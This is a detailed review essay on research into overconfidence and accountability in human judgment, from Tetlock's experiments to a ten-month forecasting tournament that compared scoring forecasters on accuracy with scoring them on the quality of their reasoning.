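The two groups' calibration differed only among lawyers who gave themselves less than a 45% chance of success. In that range, those who had not thought of reasons first were far too pessimistic, while those who had were well calibrated. This difference is probably due to chance, as the range included only 38 lawyers from one group and 27 from the other. The two groups also stated almost the same probabilities (26% and 28% on average), so the difference came from how many of their cases succeeded, and thinking for a minute about how a case might fail is unlikely to have changed that.

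The study doesn't strictly contradict the earlier experiments. A rough 95% interval for the effect on the lawyers' average probability runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 4 points, which includes the drops of 2.3 and 0.9 points that Koriat and colleagues observed. But even a drop of 4 points would have removed only about half of the lawyers' overconfidence.

Lawyers may also be unusual. Someone preparing for trial has presumably spent weeks thinking about the other side's case, so she learns nothing new by writing down one of its arguments. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues note that lawyers have a professional duty to argue for their clients and need to appear confident to attract them. Eighteen of the lawyers they asked for reasons gave none. When the others explained why they might fail, they usually began with the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury. Only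 about 3% began with the skill or preparation of the lawyers, including their own.

Doctors also need to consider alternatives, but *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that prompting them to do so improves their reasoning. The technique therefore has better support for trivia questions and laboratory judgments than for professional work.

### Overrating one's own arguments

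People may also be too confident in the reasons themselves. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked people to rate from one to seven how well they could justify their position on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and universal health care. Participants then wrote the best argument they could for their position on four of the topics and rated themselves again. Writing showed people some of the weaknesses in their arguments, and the average rating among the 95 people analyzed fell from 4.40 to 3.72. In a follow-up using 36 arguments, people still rated their own arguments higher than independent judges did, with an average of 4.03 compared with 3.31.

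People who cared more about the topics gave themselves higher ratings before and after writing. The judges didn't find their arguments significantly better, although 36 arguments are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Fisher and Keil then tried several remedies. Asking people to list pros and cons didn't help, and neither did having them first write about a time when careful reasoning had served them well. In the last study, people wrote arguments for the opposing side before rating how well they could defend their own. Those who cared more about the topic no longer rated themselves significantly higher, but people overrated themselves as much as ever. Their average rating fell from 4.20 to 3.47 after they wrote their own argument. So arguing the other side seems to correct for strong feelings about a topic, but not for people's general tendency to expect a better argument than they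 can produce.

These studies measured what people thought of their arguments, not how confident they were in their positions. Someone could discover that she argues badly for universal health care and remain just as sure that it is a good idea. She might be right to stay sure, if her view rests on good evidence she has forgotten. But the results suggest that a person's sense of having good reasons is poor evidence that she has them, at least until she has tried to write them down.

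### What to ask a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks the president has an 80% chance of surviving the year, and her editor asks for her reasons. She will probably explain why the president will survive, perhaps adding that nothing is certain. The general-knowledge experiments suggest that this will barely change her estimate. Her explanation may be useful to the editor, but he shouldn't assume the forecast is better calibrated because it came with reasons.

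If he instead asks for the best case that the president will fall, she has to look for evidence she may have neglected, such as a general who has stopped appearing in public. Writing this case separately should make it harder for her to offer only a token objection to her own argument. If she then lowers her estimate of his chance of survival to 70%, her forecasts should improve as long as presidents in such cases survive less than 75% of the time.

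However, this request can create another bias. Explaining how the president could fall may make his fall seem more likely, even if the explanation is poor. The danger is greatest with rare events, because a forecaster can nearly always think of a story in which one happens. If 5% of presidents in comparable trouble fall, and a vivid account of a coup raises her forecast from 5% to 15%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.095 to 0.115. If she already considers an event unlikely, she may need to explain again why it usually doesn't happen before she settles on a number.

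## Justifying a judgment to other people

A forecaster who expects to justify her forecast to an editor may reason differently even before he asks for her reasons. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) traces research on accountability to negotiation experiments in the early 1970s. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented had more trouble reaching one, probably because they wanted to look tough. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found benefits in other settings. For instance, people who expected to explain their views on a legal case remembered more of the evidence, and the order in which they heard it did not sway them.

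Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to find when accountability reduces a bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes the bias worse. They concluded that the effect depends largely on whether people respond with pre-emptive self-criticism or defensive bolstering. In pre-emptive self-criticism, people look for the objections a reasonable critic might raise and take them into account before settling on a view. In defensive bolstering, they look for reasons to support a position they have already taken. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that bolstering "makes people more extreme and more rigid".

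### When people criticise themselves in advance

According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to criticize their own thinking when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience seems well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both accuracy and how people reached their judgment.

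Suppose a forecaster has not yet read anything about a president's troubles. On Monday she learns that on Friday she will have to explain her estimate of his chance of losing office to three specialists on the country. She doesn't know their views, and they want the best estimate they can get. Since she can't guess which answer would please them, her best preparation is to look for weaknesses in her own argument. Changing any one of these conditions gives her an easier way to prepare:

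- She learns about the meeting only after publishing an estimate of 20%. Changing it now would be embarrassing, so she spends the week collecting reasons for 20%.
- She knows that all three specialists expect the president to fall. She can avoid an argument by moving towards their view.
- Her audience is three sports reporters who have never followed the country. A fluent story will satisfy them, so she has less reason to check it.
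- The president's press office demands the explanation. She thinks it has no business asking, and she either ignores the demand or digs in.
- The specialists are choosing guests for a television debate and want someone entertaining. She prepares a bold claim.

These are the conditions under which people will examine their own views critically, but the experimental results are less encouraging about whether this makes their judgments more accurate.

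### Taking a stand before or after thinking

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 participants for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their views to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of those who expected a conversation knew nothing about the other person, and the rest knew that he or she was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before committing themselves by rating the policies, and half wrote them down afterwards.

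The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures whether the writer recognises different sides of an issue and relates them. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve it, but worried about executing an innocent person, would score 3. To score 5, that person would have to connect the two considerations, for example by supporting execution only when guilt is certain and the crime especially vicious.

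| Audience | Complexity: thoughts first | Complexity: stand first | Liberal views (1 to 7): thoughts first | Liberal views (1 to 7): stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

As Tetlock and his co-authors had predicted, people's thinking was most complex when they wrote before taking a stand and didn't know the audience's views. But even their average complexity score of 2.05 is low, roughly equivalent to a one-sided argument with a qualification.

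After taking a stand, people who expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts than people who were anonymous. Taking a stand did not by itself simplify thoughts, since anonymous participants wrote about equally complex thoughts before and after rating the policies. Apparently, people became defensive only when they had taken a stand and expected to defend it to others.

The experiment also suggests that an early warning is not enough to prevent defensiveness. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they rated the policies, but those who later became defensive had not had time to work through the issues first. So if an editor tells a forecaster that she will have to defend her estimate and then asks for a number on the spot, the forecaster may defend that number instead of making a careful estimate.

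When people knew the audience's views and wrote first, they moved towards those views. Compared with anonymous participants, they were 0.69 points more liberal for a liberal audience and 0.43 points less liberal for a conservative one. The shift towards the conservative audience may have been smaller because the participants were generally liberal, listing 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

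### Predictions with a right answer

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) studied predictions that, unlike views on capital punishment, could be checked for accuracy. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items in a personality questionnaire, and predicted how the same people had answered 16 others. Some participants were anonymous, some learned before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and some learned this only after seeing those answers.

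Those who knew from the start made more accurate predictions than the other two groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Caring more about the task probably doesn't explain this. Tetlock and colleagues note that telling people a judgment is important has made them more overconfident.

Other experiments have found gains in confidence more consistently than gains in accuracy. In their 1996 experiments, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates improved participants' calibration or discrimination but not their overall accuracy. They suggested that people who have to justify their procedure feel safe as long as they can defend it, while people who are judged only on results feel more stress and get no guidance on how to do better.

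However, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that the two kinds of accountability also differed in how the experimenters treated people. In the studies by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates and in several others, participants who answered for their procedure expected an interview, while those who answered for results were only offered money for doing well. An interview may suggest that the experimenter respects participants and is interested in what they think, which could explain some of the advantage of justifying a procedure.

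Ashton's 1992 experiment is better evidence for a gain in accuracy. People rated corporate bonds more accurately when they had to justify their ratings. But the audience may not have caused the improvement, since Hoffmann and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of gains without social pressure.

*The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000) is a more demanding test of Tetlock's procedure. Each of 112 students read personality test scores for 100 men and predicted how antisocial each man was, from 0 to 19. They also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Half the students answered anonymously, and half expected to justify their strategy in a taped discussion in front of their peers.

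The students saw between two and eight test scores for each man, and Ruscio told them which were good predictors and which were poor. The good predictors had correlations of 0.34 to 0.43 with the answer, so even someone who used them perfectly would often have been wrong. Accountability did not affect accuracy. It made the students' confidence more appropriate, but only with some combinations of test scores.

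Ruscio had expected roughly this result. To predict well, people have to consider all the useful evidence and ignore the rest. He argued that accountability encourages them to consider more evidence but doesn't make them better at ignoring what is useless. The students met the two conditions that Tetlock's experiments had emphasised, since they knew about the discussion in advance and had no particular reason to think they knew their peers' views. The gain in accuracy that Tetlock and Kim found therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the audience.

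### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

More thought can make a judgment worse if it leads people to find meaning in irrelevant facts. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested this in *Accountability* with 160 students, half of whom expected a taped interview about how they formed impressions of people. The students predicted the grades of a student named Robert, who was described as studying either 3 or 31 hours a week. They also judged how likely a therapy patient named David was to be a child abuser, after reading either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem or that he volunteered at a school and wanted to adopt a second child.

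Some students read only these facts. Others also read details that at least 80% of an earlier group had rated as useless for the prediction, for example, that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Two other groups read additional relevant facts, which pointed either in the same direction as the original facts or in the opposite direction.

The researchers measured how far each prediction was from average. The average was a grade of 3.0 out of 4.0 for Robert and the middle of an 11-point scale for David.

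| Information | Robert: anonymous | Robert: accountable | David: anonymous | David: accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Opposing facts added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant facts pulled everyone's predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Anonymous students' predictions moved 45% of the way to the average for Robert and 38% for David, while accountable students' predictions moved 82% of the way for both.

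The students' notes suggest how this happened. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. Another read that he had never dated anyone for more than two months and inferred that he was emotionally unstable and that this would hurt his grades. Tetlock and Boettger noticed that accountable students were particularly determined to find some use for the irrelevant facts.

Dilution may not have made the predictions less accurate. Robert was invented, so he had no real grades to compare them with. People also tend to make predictions that are too extreme, so Ruscio suggested that a moderate amount of dilution might help. Suppose that students who study 31 hours a week really average 3.2. An accountable student who knew only Robert's hours might predict 3.62, which is 0.42 too high, while one who had also read about the tennis might predict 3.11, which is 0.09 too low. If the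 real average is 3.5, reading about the tennis would make the prediction worse, because the first prediction would be 0.12 too high and the second 0.39 too low.

Tetlock and Boettger raised another doubt. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so the students could reasonably have assumed that the experimenter had included the tennis for a reason. The instructions said that the information might not be useful, but students who expected an interview may still have thought they should use all of it.

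Neither objection shows that the accountable students judged the evidence well. If dilution corrected an extreme prediction by the right amount, that was luck. A forecaster preparing to face specialists could easily make the same mistake, since she can always read more about a president's health, speeches and relatives. If a split in the army gives him a 40% chance of losing power, but these details lead her to say 20%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.48 to 0.56.

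### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Accountability can also lead people to choose an option because it is easy to justify. Suppose a shop sells two cameras. Camera A scores 80 out of 100 for picture quality and its battery lasts 5 hours, while camera B scores 60 and lasts 9 hours. The shop then adds camera C, which scores 55 and also lasts 9 hours. B takes better pictures than C and lasts just as long, so nobody has a good reason to buy C. Customers also learn nothing from C about whether picture quality matters more than battery life. Yet adding an option like C tends to make more people choose B, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect.

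In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) argued that C gives people a reason for choosing B. A customer may not know whether her husband cares more about pictures or batteries, but she can tell him that B is clearly better than C. Simonson predicted a similar "compromise effect" if the shop instead added a camera that scored 40 and lasted 13 hours. B would then be the middle option and should gain customers relative to A. He found both effects in his experiments, and both tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

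A forecaster might do something similar with published estimates. If two colleagues have estimated 5% and 40%, she can present 20% as the moderate view. If someone else then publishes an estimate of 70%, even without new evidence, the 40% estimate will start to look moderate.

Simonson's theory was about people who don't know their audience's preferences, and the students who judged Robert and David didn't know their interviewer's views either. So not knowing an audience's views, which encourages self-criticism, can also encourage people to make safe choices or use every fact available. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions help to predict when people will put more effort into a judgment, but more effort improves accuracy only on some tasks.

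People may also have an audience in mind other than the one in front of them. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) recruited account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to their own constituency, the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. They also moved towards the style that this group favoured. A copywriter might, for instance, play down a customer survey because other copywriters distrust surveys. A forecaster who knows nothing about the specialists she will meet on Friday may still write with other forecasters in mind.

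### Changing one's mind or only one's answer

If a forecaster raises her estimate from 20% to 30% before meeting a pessimistic editor, she may have been persuaded by the arguments she expects him to make, or she may be humouring him. If she is humouring him, she still believes 20%, and the editor doesn't get the information he asked for. Researchers have used several methods to tell these possibilities apart.

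One way to test whether accountability changes how people think or only what they are willing to say is to vary when they learn about the audience. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, some participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions, while others learned this after seeing the evidence but before making their predictions. Those who learned late did no better than anonymous participants, unlike those who had known from the start. If accountability affected only what people were willing to say, it should have changed both groups' answers equally. The early warning must have affected how people read or interpreted the evidence.

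Varying the evidence also showed that general caution, such as a fear of looking foolish, can't explain accountable students' predictions about Robert and David. With only the original facts, their predictions were no more moderate than those of anonymous students. With additional supporting facts, their predictions were further from the average, by a whole point on the 11-point scale in David's case. Accountable students did, however, report slightly less confidence in their predictions.

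Tetlock and Boettger also tested whether complex thinking explained the stronger dilution. Among students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −0.36. It weakened to −0.21 when the researchers controlled for how complex the students' notes were. This change fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't randomly assign students to think in complex ways.

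A more direct method is to compare what people write privately with what they tell the audience. In the experiment on political issues, the researchers promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, but the conversation partner would see the policy ratings. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a conservative partner listed an average of 0.93 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.49 for those expecting a liberal. If people were only flattering their partner, only the ratings should have shifted.

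Tetlock and his co-authors had expected conformity to be a quick, almost automatic way of avoiding effort. But people who took a stand immediately hardly conformed. Those who did conform had apparently tried to imagine how their partner saw the issues and come to agree with some of it. Controlling for the private thoughts reduced the shift in ratings but didn't eliminate it, so some of the shift may have been flattery. The remainder could also be due to measurement error, since counting thoughts as liberal or conservative is a crude measure of someone's beliefs.

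This kind of conformity is harder to detect than flattery because the forecaster sincerely believes her new estimate. The new estimate may even be more accurate if the editor knows more than she does. But if five forecasters prepare for the same editor, their estimates may agree partly because each forecaster has been imagining his opinions, so he would be wrong to treat them as five independent judgments.

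### Outside the laboratory

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) identified 266 experiments on accountability, published up to 2016, on subjects that include auditing, negotiation and job interviews. Hall and colleagues (2015) still used the distinction between self-criticism and defensiveness to explain why the timing of accountability and the audience's views matter. But they found mixed results in research since 1998, and linked accountability at work to both greater job satisfaction and greater tension. Tetlock told Beck that only specialised and carefully designed forms of accountability do much good.

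Later work also provides some evidence of the harmful effects. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which having to justify a procedure made people more susceptible to decoys like camera C. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), a chapter in a report on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability can make people more reluctant to abandon a failing project and more averse to risk. In 1979, for example, Fox and Staw found that people put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

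Patil and colleagues doubt that the benefits carry over easily to organisations. In most experiments, participants who had to justify their procedure didn't know which procedures the evaluators considered good, so they had to find one that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually do know. For example, Tetlock and Mellers list the official standards for American intelligence analysts, which require them to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly and consider alternative explanations. These standards are sensible, but an analyst who knows them can add a paragraph on alternatives without taking any of them seriously. If the approved procedure is bad, accountability may only make people follow it more closely.

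Small differences in wording could matter too. Patil and colleagues expect people to respond differently to a friendly request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" than to an order to justify their views. They think accountability will do less good when it suggests to people that their evaluators consider them lazy or incompetent.

A professional forecaster will also find it hard to keep meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants in an experiment usually face an unfamiliar audience once, but a forecaster may work for the same editor for years and will soon learn what he thinks. She also has to revise forecasts she has already published, so she often has a position to defend when new evidence arrives. Her editor could avoid some of these problems by having her explain each revision to a reviewer she doesn't know before she settles on a new number.

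Unlike the researchers in the experiments with personality questionnaires and antisocial men, the reviewer would not know the right answer, because nobody can look up whether the president will fall. Even a well-informed reviewer who cares about accuracy can judge only whether her argument seems sound, and she may learn to convince him long before either of them finds out whether her forecasts are accurate.

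## Being scored on reasoning or on results: a ten-month forecasting experiment

Chang and colleagues followed forecasters for ten months as they predicted real events, scoring some on accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning and some on both. Most laboratory experiments on accountability, by contrast, last a single session and use questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

### The tournament and its guidelines

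The experiment was part of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events, and the researchers belonged to one of them, the Good Judgment Project. In the final season, which began in August 2014, the questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters chose which of the 137 questions to answer. They could write a rationale for each forecast and revise the forecast any time before the question closed.

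The 1,850 people in the experiment were mostly American men, and nearly all had university degrees. About a third worked alone, and the rest belonged to teams that shared forecasts and rationales. The scoring rules had similar effects on individuals and teams, so the researchers combined the two groups in most analyses.

Before learning how the researchers would score them, everyone took a 90-minute online course. It taught ten guidelines, whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW:

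- Comparison classes: find a suitable one and work out how often the event happened in it.
- Hunt for information: learn where to look for relevant evidence.
- Adjust: revise the forecast as news arrives and the deadline approaches.
- Models: look for mathematical or statistical models of the subject.
- Post-mortems: review old forecasts, good and bad, for lessons.
- Select effort: spend time on the questions where it is most likely to help.
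- Know the power players: work out what the main political actors want and what they can do.
- Norms and protocols: check the laws and procedures that institutions follow.
- Other perspectives: consider pressure from below, such as populist movements.
- Wildcards: remember that chance limits what anyone can predict.

These guidelines had a good record. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that people who took some version of the course forecast 6 to 12% more accurately, depending on the season, than people randomly assigned to no training. In the final season, the researchers also asked trained forecasters to tick which guidelines they had used in each rationale. Using a comparison class was associated with better accuracy, although forecasters ticked it in only about one in eight of the rationales where they ticked any guideline. Post-mortems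 were associated with worse accuracy, probably because people tend to write them after a bad forecast. These are only correlations, and people who think of looking for a comparison class may be better forecasters anyway.

### Turning reasoning into a score

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups of just over 600 each. They told the accuracy group to forecast as accurately as possible, by whatever method worked. They told the reasoning group that only the quality of their reasoning would count, so bad luck on a question couldn't hurt their score. The combined group's score gave equal weight to reasoning and accuracy.

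The reasoning score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. Using data from the previous three seasons, the researchers looked for habits that had gone with accuracy. For people working alone, they settled on four:

- how many forecasts someone made per question
- how many links she put in each rationale
- how often she clicked on news stories within the website
- how many of her rationales she flagged as "key comments"

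The best performer on these measures scored 50 and the worst scored 0. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted.

The other half came from forecasters elsewhere in the tournament, who rated the key comments. They had taken the same course as the writers and weren't competing with them. They rated how useful each comment was for their own forecast and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. Each comment had about eleven raters on average. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters before turning the averages into a score from 0 to 50.

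The groups also got different feedback. People in the accuracy group saw their Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, and could see their ranking. People in the reasoning group got a monthly reasoning score and examples of good rationales. They learned how each question turned out, but didn't get their Brier scores until the season ended. The combined group got both kinds of score.

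### How accurate the groups were

In the main analysis, the researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day, scored the average against what eventually happened, and then averaged these scores across 135 questions. The last column below converts each score into a probability. A forecaster who always gave that probability to whichever of two outcomes later occurred would get the same score.

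| Group | Brier score of the pooled forecast | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Combined | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |

The reasoning group did significantly worse than both of the others, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the accuracy group and 0.15 compared with the combined group. The standard deviation is the spread of scores across questions, so the scoring rule mattered much less than how hard the question was. A rough 95% interval for the gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups, calculated from the published test, runs from 0.02 to 0.08.

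Individual forecasters differed less. The typical member of the reasoning group scored about 0.018 worse than the typical member of the accuracy group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. It was not significant when the researchers measured errors by their absolute size instead of squaring them. Members of the combined group were about as accurate as members of the accuracy group on both measures.

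The gap between the pooled forecasts grew while a question was open. According to the researchers' model, it was about 0.02 on the day an early question opened and 0.06 on the day the question closed. The gap was only about 0.01 wider for the latest questions of the season than for the earliest. Among individuals, however, the accuracy and reasoning groups did equally well on the earliest questions, and the reasoning group was about 0.04 worse on the latest.

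These two kinds of growth probably have different causes. A group that pulls ahead as a question's deadline approaches may just be better at updating its forecasts, while a group that does better on new questions in May than in September has more likely learned something general about forecasting. The published figures also overstate the certainty of the growth within questions, because a crowd's forecast on Tuesday is nearly the same as its forecast on Monday and adds little new evidence.

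About 80% of the reasoning group stayed to the end, compared with 85% of the accuracy group. If the people who left were unusually good or bad forecasters, that could account for a little of the difference in accuracy between the groups.

### Rewarding reasons and giving reasons

Everyone in the experiment could write rationales, so these results don't show whether giving reasons makes forecasts worse. In the training experiment that ran in the same season, Chang and colleagues found that about three quarters of forecasters wrote them, whether or not they had taken the course. The three scoring rules changed how much people gained from a good rationale or a good forecast. A test of whether writing reasons affects accuracy would have to stop some people from writing any.

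The combined group helps to show whether the reasoning group did poorly because a grade for reasoning does harm, perhaps by distracting people or making them cautious, or because nobody was grading its accuracy. If the grade for reasoning were the main problem, the combined group should have done poorly too. Its pooled forecasts were only 0.020 worse than the accuracy group's, and its members showed no detectable loss as individuals. The reasoning group's pooled forecasts were another 0.033 worse, so most of the loss seems to come from dropping the accuracy score. The comparison can't fully separate the two causes, because the combined group also had only half as much incentive to be accurate, and a rough 95% interval for its individual members runs from 0.02 better than the accuracy group to 0.02 worse.

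An accuracy score gives people both a reason to try and information about their mistakes, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a coup that doesn't happen. She learns that there was no coup whichever group she is in. In the accuracy group, she also learns that she scored 0.08 and ranked below most of the others, which might prompt her to ask what they had noticed. In the reasoning group, she would have to work out her own score and have no other scores to compare it with.

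One participant's account suggests that forecasters can learn a good deal from outcomes alone. Mary Pat Campbell, an actuary who joined for the final season, wrote in Forecasting and Futurism (2015) that looking back at closed questions and her own old forecasts was "the most valuable portion of the project for me". She found that she had revised her forecasts too rarely and had confused whether a financial index would cross a threshold at any time with whether it would be above it at the end. She earned extra points for flagging key comments and ticking guideline boxes, but doesn't say which group she was in. The reasoning group could have learned the same lessons, though its members had less to gain from looking for them.

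### The forecasters who answered to nobody

Chang and colleagues also report a much larger difference, of 0.49 standard deviations, on a separate website. There, the pooled forecast of people accountable for accuracy scored 0.282, while that of people not accountable for anything scored 0.411. They conclude that any accountability helps, and that accountability for accuracy helps about twice as much as accountability for reasoning.

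The paper gives conflicting accounts of how people were placed in these two groups. According to its section on participants, people were randomly assigned to one or the other after joining the website. According to its results section, the groups were not well matched, and assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. The second passage most likely refers to the main experiment, since nobody assigned people at random between the two websites. The separate website recruited through press coverage of earlier seasons and had fewer entry requirements.

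If that reading is right, 0.411 can fairly be compared with 0.282 but not with the reasoning group's 0.330. That would undermine the estimate that one kind of accountability is twice as good as the other, which depends on combining results from both websites. Recruitment may not have mattered much, though, because the groups held accountable for accuracy on the two websites scored almost the same (0.282 and 0.277).

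Even with random assignment, the two groups on the separate website differed in more than accountability. The accountable group took a 15-minute course and received scores, while the unaccountable group got no training or feedback. The researchers argue that training can't explain the gap, because in the main experiment an untrained group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, slightly better than the trained group's 0.277. The lack of feedback is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who never sees a score may make a forecast in September and not look at it again, which could greatly reduce accuracy on questions that stay open for months.

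Welton Chang, the paper's lead author, reached a more cautious conclusion in his doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017). Across a series of studies, holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance plays a large part, and sometimes made it worse. Some kinds of accountability helped in some settings. He gives world politics as an example of an environment dominated by chance, so the large benefit in the tournament may be unusual.

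### Conformity or a poor scoring system

Chang and colleagues expected the reasoning group to do well at first and fall behind later. Standard guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, but they can't cover everything, and the world changes. Someone who answers for her reasoning can always defend herself by showing that she followed the guidelines, so she has little reason to try anything else. She may also watch her own thinking so closely that her judgment suffers. Someone who answers for accuracy can experiment and keep whatever works. The reasoning group did fall behind later, but the expected early advantage mostly didn't appear.

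A laboratory study by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, supports part of this account. Participants learned to make predictions from several cues. Those held accountable for their process tended to follow the rules too closely, while those held accountable for outcomes tended to deviate from them too much. So outcome accountability has a drawback too, which might be larger where the rules are better or feedback is scarcer.

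The tournament results contain another hint of conformity. The reasoning group's disadvantage was about three times as large in the pooled forecasts as among individuals (0.053 against 0.018). Pooling helps most when people disagree. If two forecasters give an event chances of 50% and 90% and it happens, their scores average 0.26, but their pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Two forecasters who both said 70% would gain nothing from pooling. The reasoning group may therefore have gained less because its members' forecasts were more alike, as one would expect if they had all studied the same model rationales. However, the two analyses handled days and questions differently, which could also explain some of the difference.

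Other evidence fits the conformity account badly. In the paper's online appendix, people who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, and this was equally true in all three groups. If following the guidelines had held people back, those in the reasoning group who used them most should have done worse, or at least gained less. The reasoning group was still less accurate than the accuracy group at any given level of guideline use. This doesn't prove that the guidelines helped, since conscientious people probably both report using more guidelines and make better forecasts. But it suggests that something other than the guidelines made the reasoning group less accurate.

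The scoring is one possible explanation. The four habits had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, when nobody earned points for them. A forecaster who reads widely naturally puts more links in her rationales, but adding links to earn points won't make her better informed. Keeping the exact list of habits secret made such gaming harder, but it also made it harder for forecasters to know what to improve.

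The peer ratings had problems too. Raters preferred comments that were longer and applied more of the guidelines, and once the researchers accounted for this, the reasoning group's comments were no more useful than the accuracy group's. The ratings were still informative, because more accurate forecasters tended to write comments that raters found more useful (usefulness and Brier scores correlated at −0.27). But the ratings arrived late. The researchers warned in the feedback letter that the ratings were new and might not reach people until the end of the season, and for the first three months the reasoning group got only examples of good comments. As printed, the letter to the reasoning group also opens with a statement that the researchers will judge them on accuracy, which is presumably a mistake.

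Late ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between individuals was larger for questions later in the season, when the ratings were arriving. Chang and colleagues accept that they could try only one scoring system and that a different one might have worked better. They reply that few organisations have tested their own guidelines nearly as well. This is a good defence of using the experiment to predict what happens when an ordinary organisation grades reasoning, but a weaker defence of the general claim that grading reasoning hinders learning. Testing that claim would require several scoring systems.

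*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments including this one, found no overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones, which would fit the tournament's result. But results varied enormously within both categories, and only three experiments were classed as using simple tasks. The table of studies also lists the tournament's participant numbers, 207 and 215, under an unrelated experiment on a computer simulation, so the estimates deserve little weight.

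### What readers learned

The reasoning group was better at helping other people. The raters were forecasting the same questions, and Chang and colleagues let them name a comment that had led them to change their own forecasts.

The *Appendix* follows one such case, a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March. One forecaster put the probability at 15% and explained that a no-fly zone would require either the Syrian government's cooperation or the destruction of its air defences, would cost about a billion dollars a month, and had no United Nations mandate. Six days later, another forecaster read this comment and four others without seeing the writer's name or group. She rated it four out of five, lowered her own forecast from 30% to 15%, and named the comment as the reason. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the reader's Brier score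 for each remaining day was 0.045 instead of 0.18. The writer got credit for this 0.135 improvement.

Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading a comment from the reasoning group, compared with 9.9% for the combined group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. The paper describes the first two groups' comments as 20 to 25% more likely to persuade than the accuracy group's, but the percentages above work out to 29% for the reasoning group and 21% for the combined group. Across all groups, 85% of the changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group wrote the comment.

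So the reasoning group's comments changed more minds, but the changes were no more likely to be improvements. If 1,000 people read comments from each group, and 85% of the changes each group causes are improvements, the reasoning group's comments will improve about 90 forecasts and worsen 16, while the accuracy group's will improve about 70 and worsen 12. Changing more minds is still a benefit, provided most changes are improvements.

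The 85% figure probably overstates how much the comments helped. Many of the questions were about whether something would happen before a deadline, and such events become less likely as time passes without them. A reader who returned to the Syrian question after a few weeks might well have lowered her forecast without reading any comments. To measure the comments' effect, the researchers would have needed to compare these changes with ones people made without reading comments. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, as long as their comments went to similar readers at similar times.

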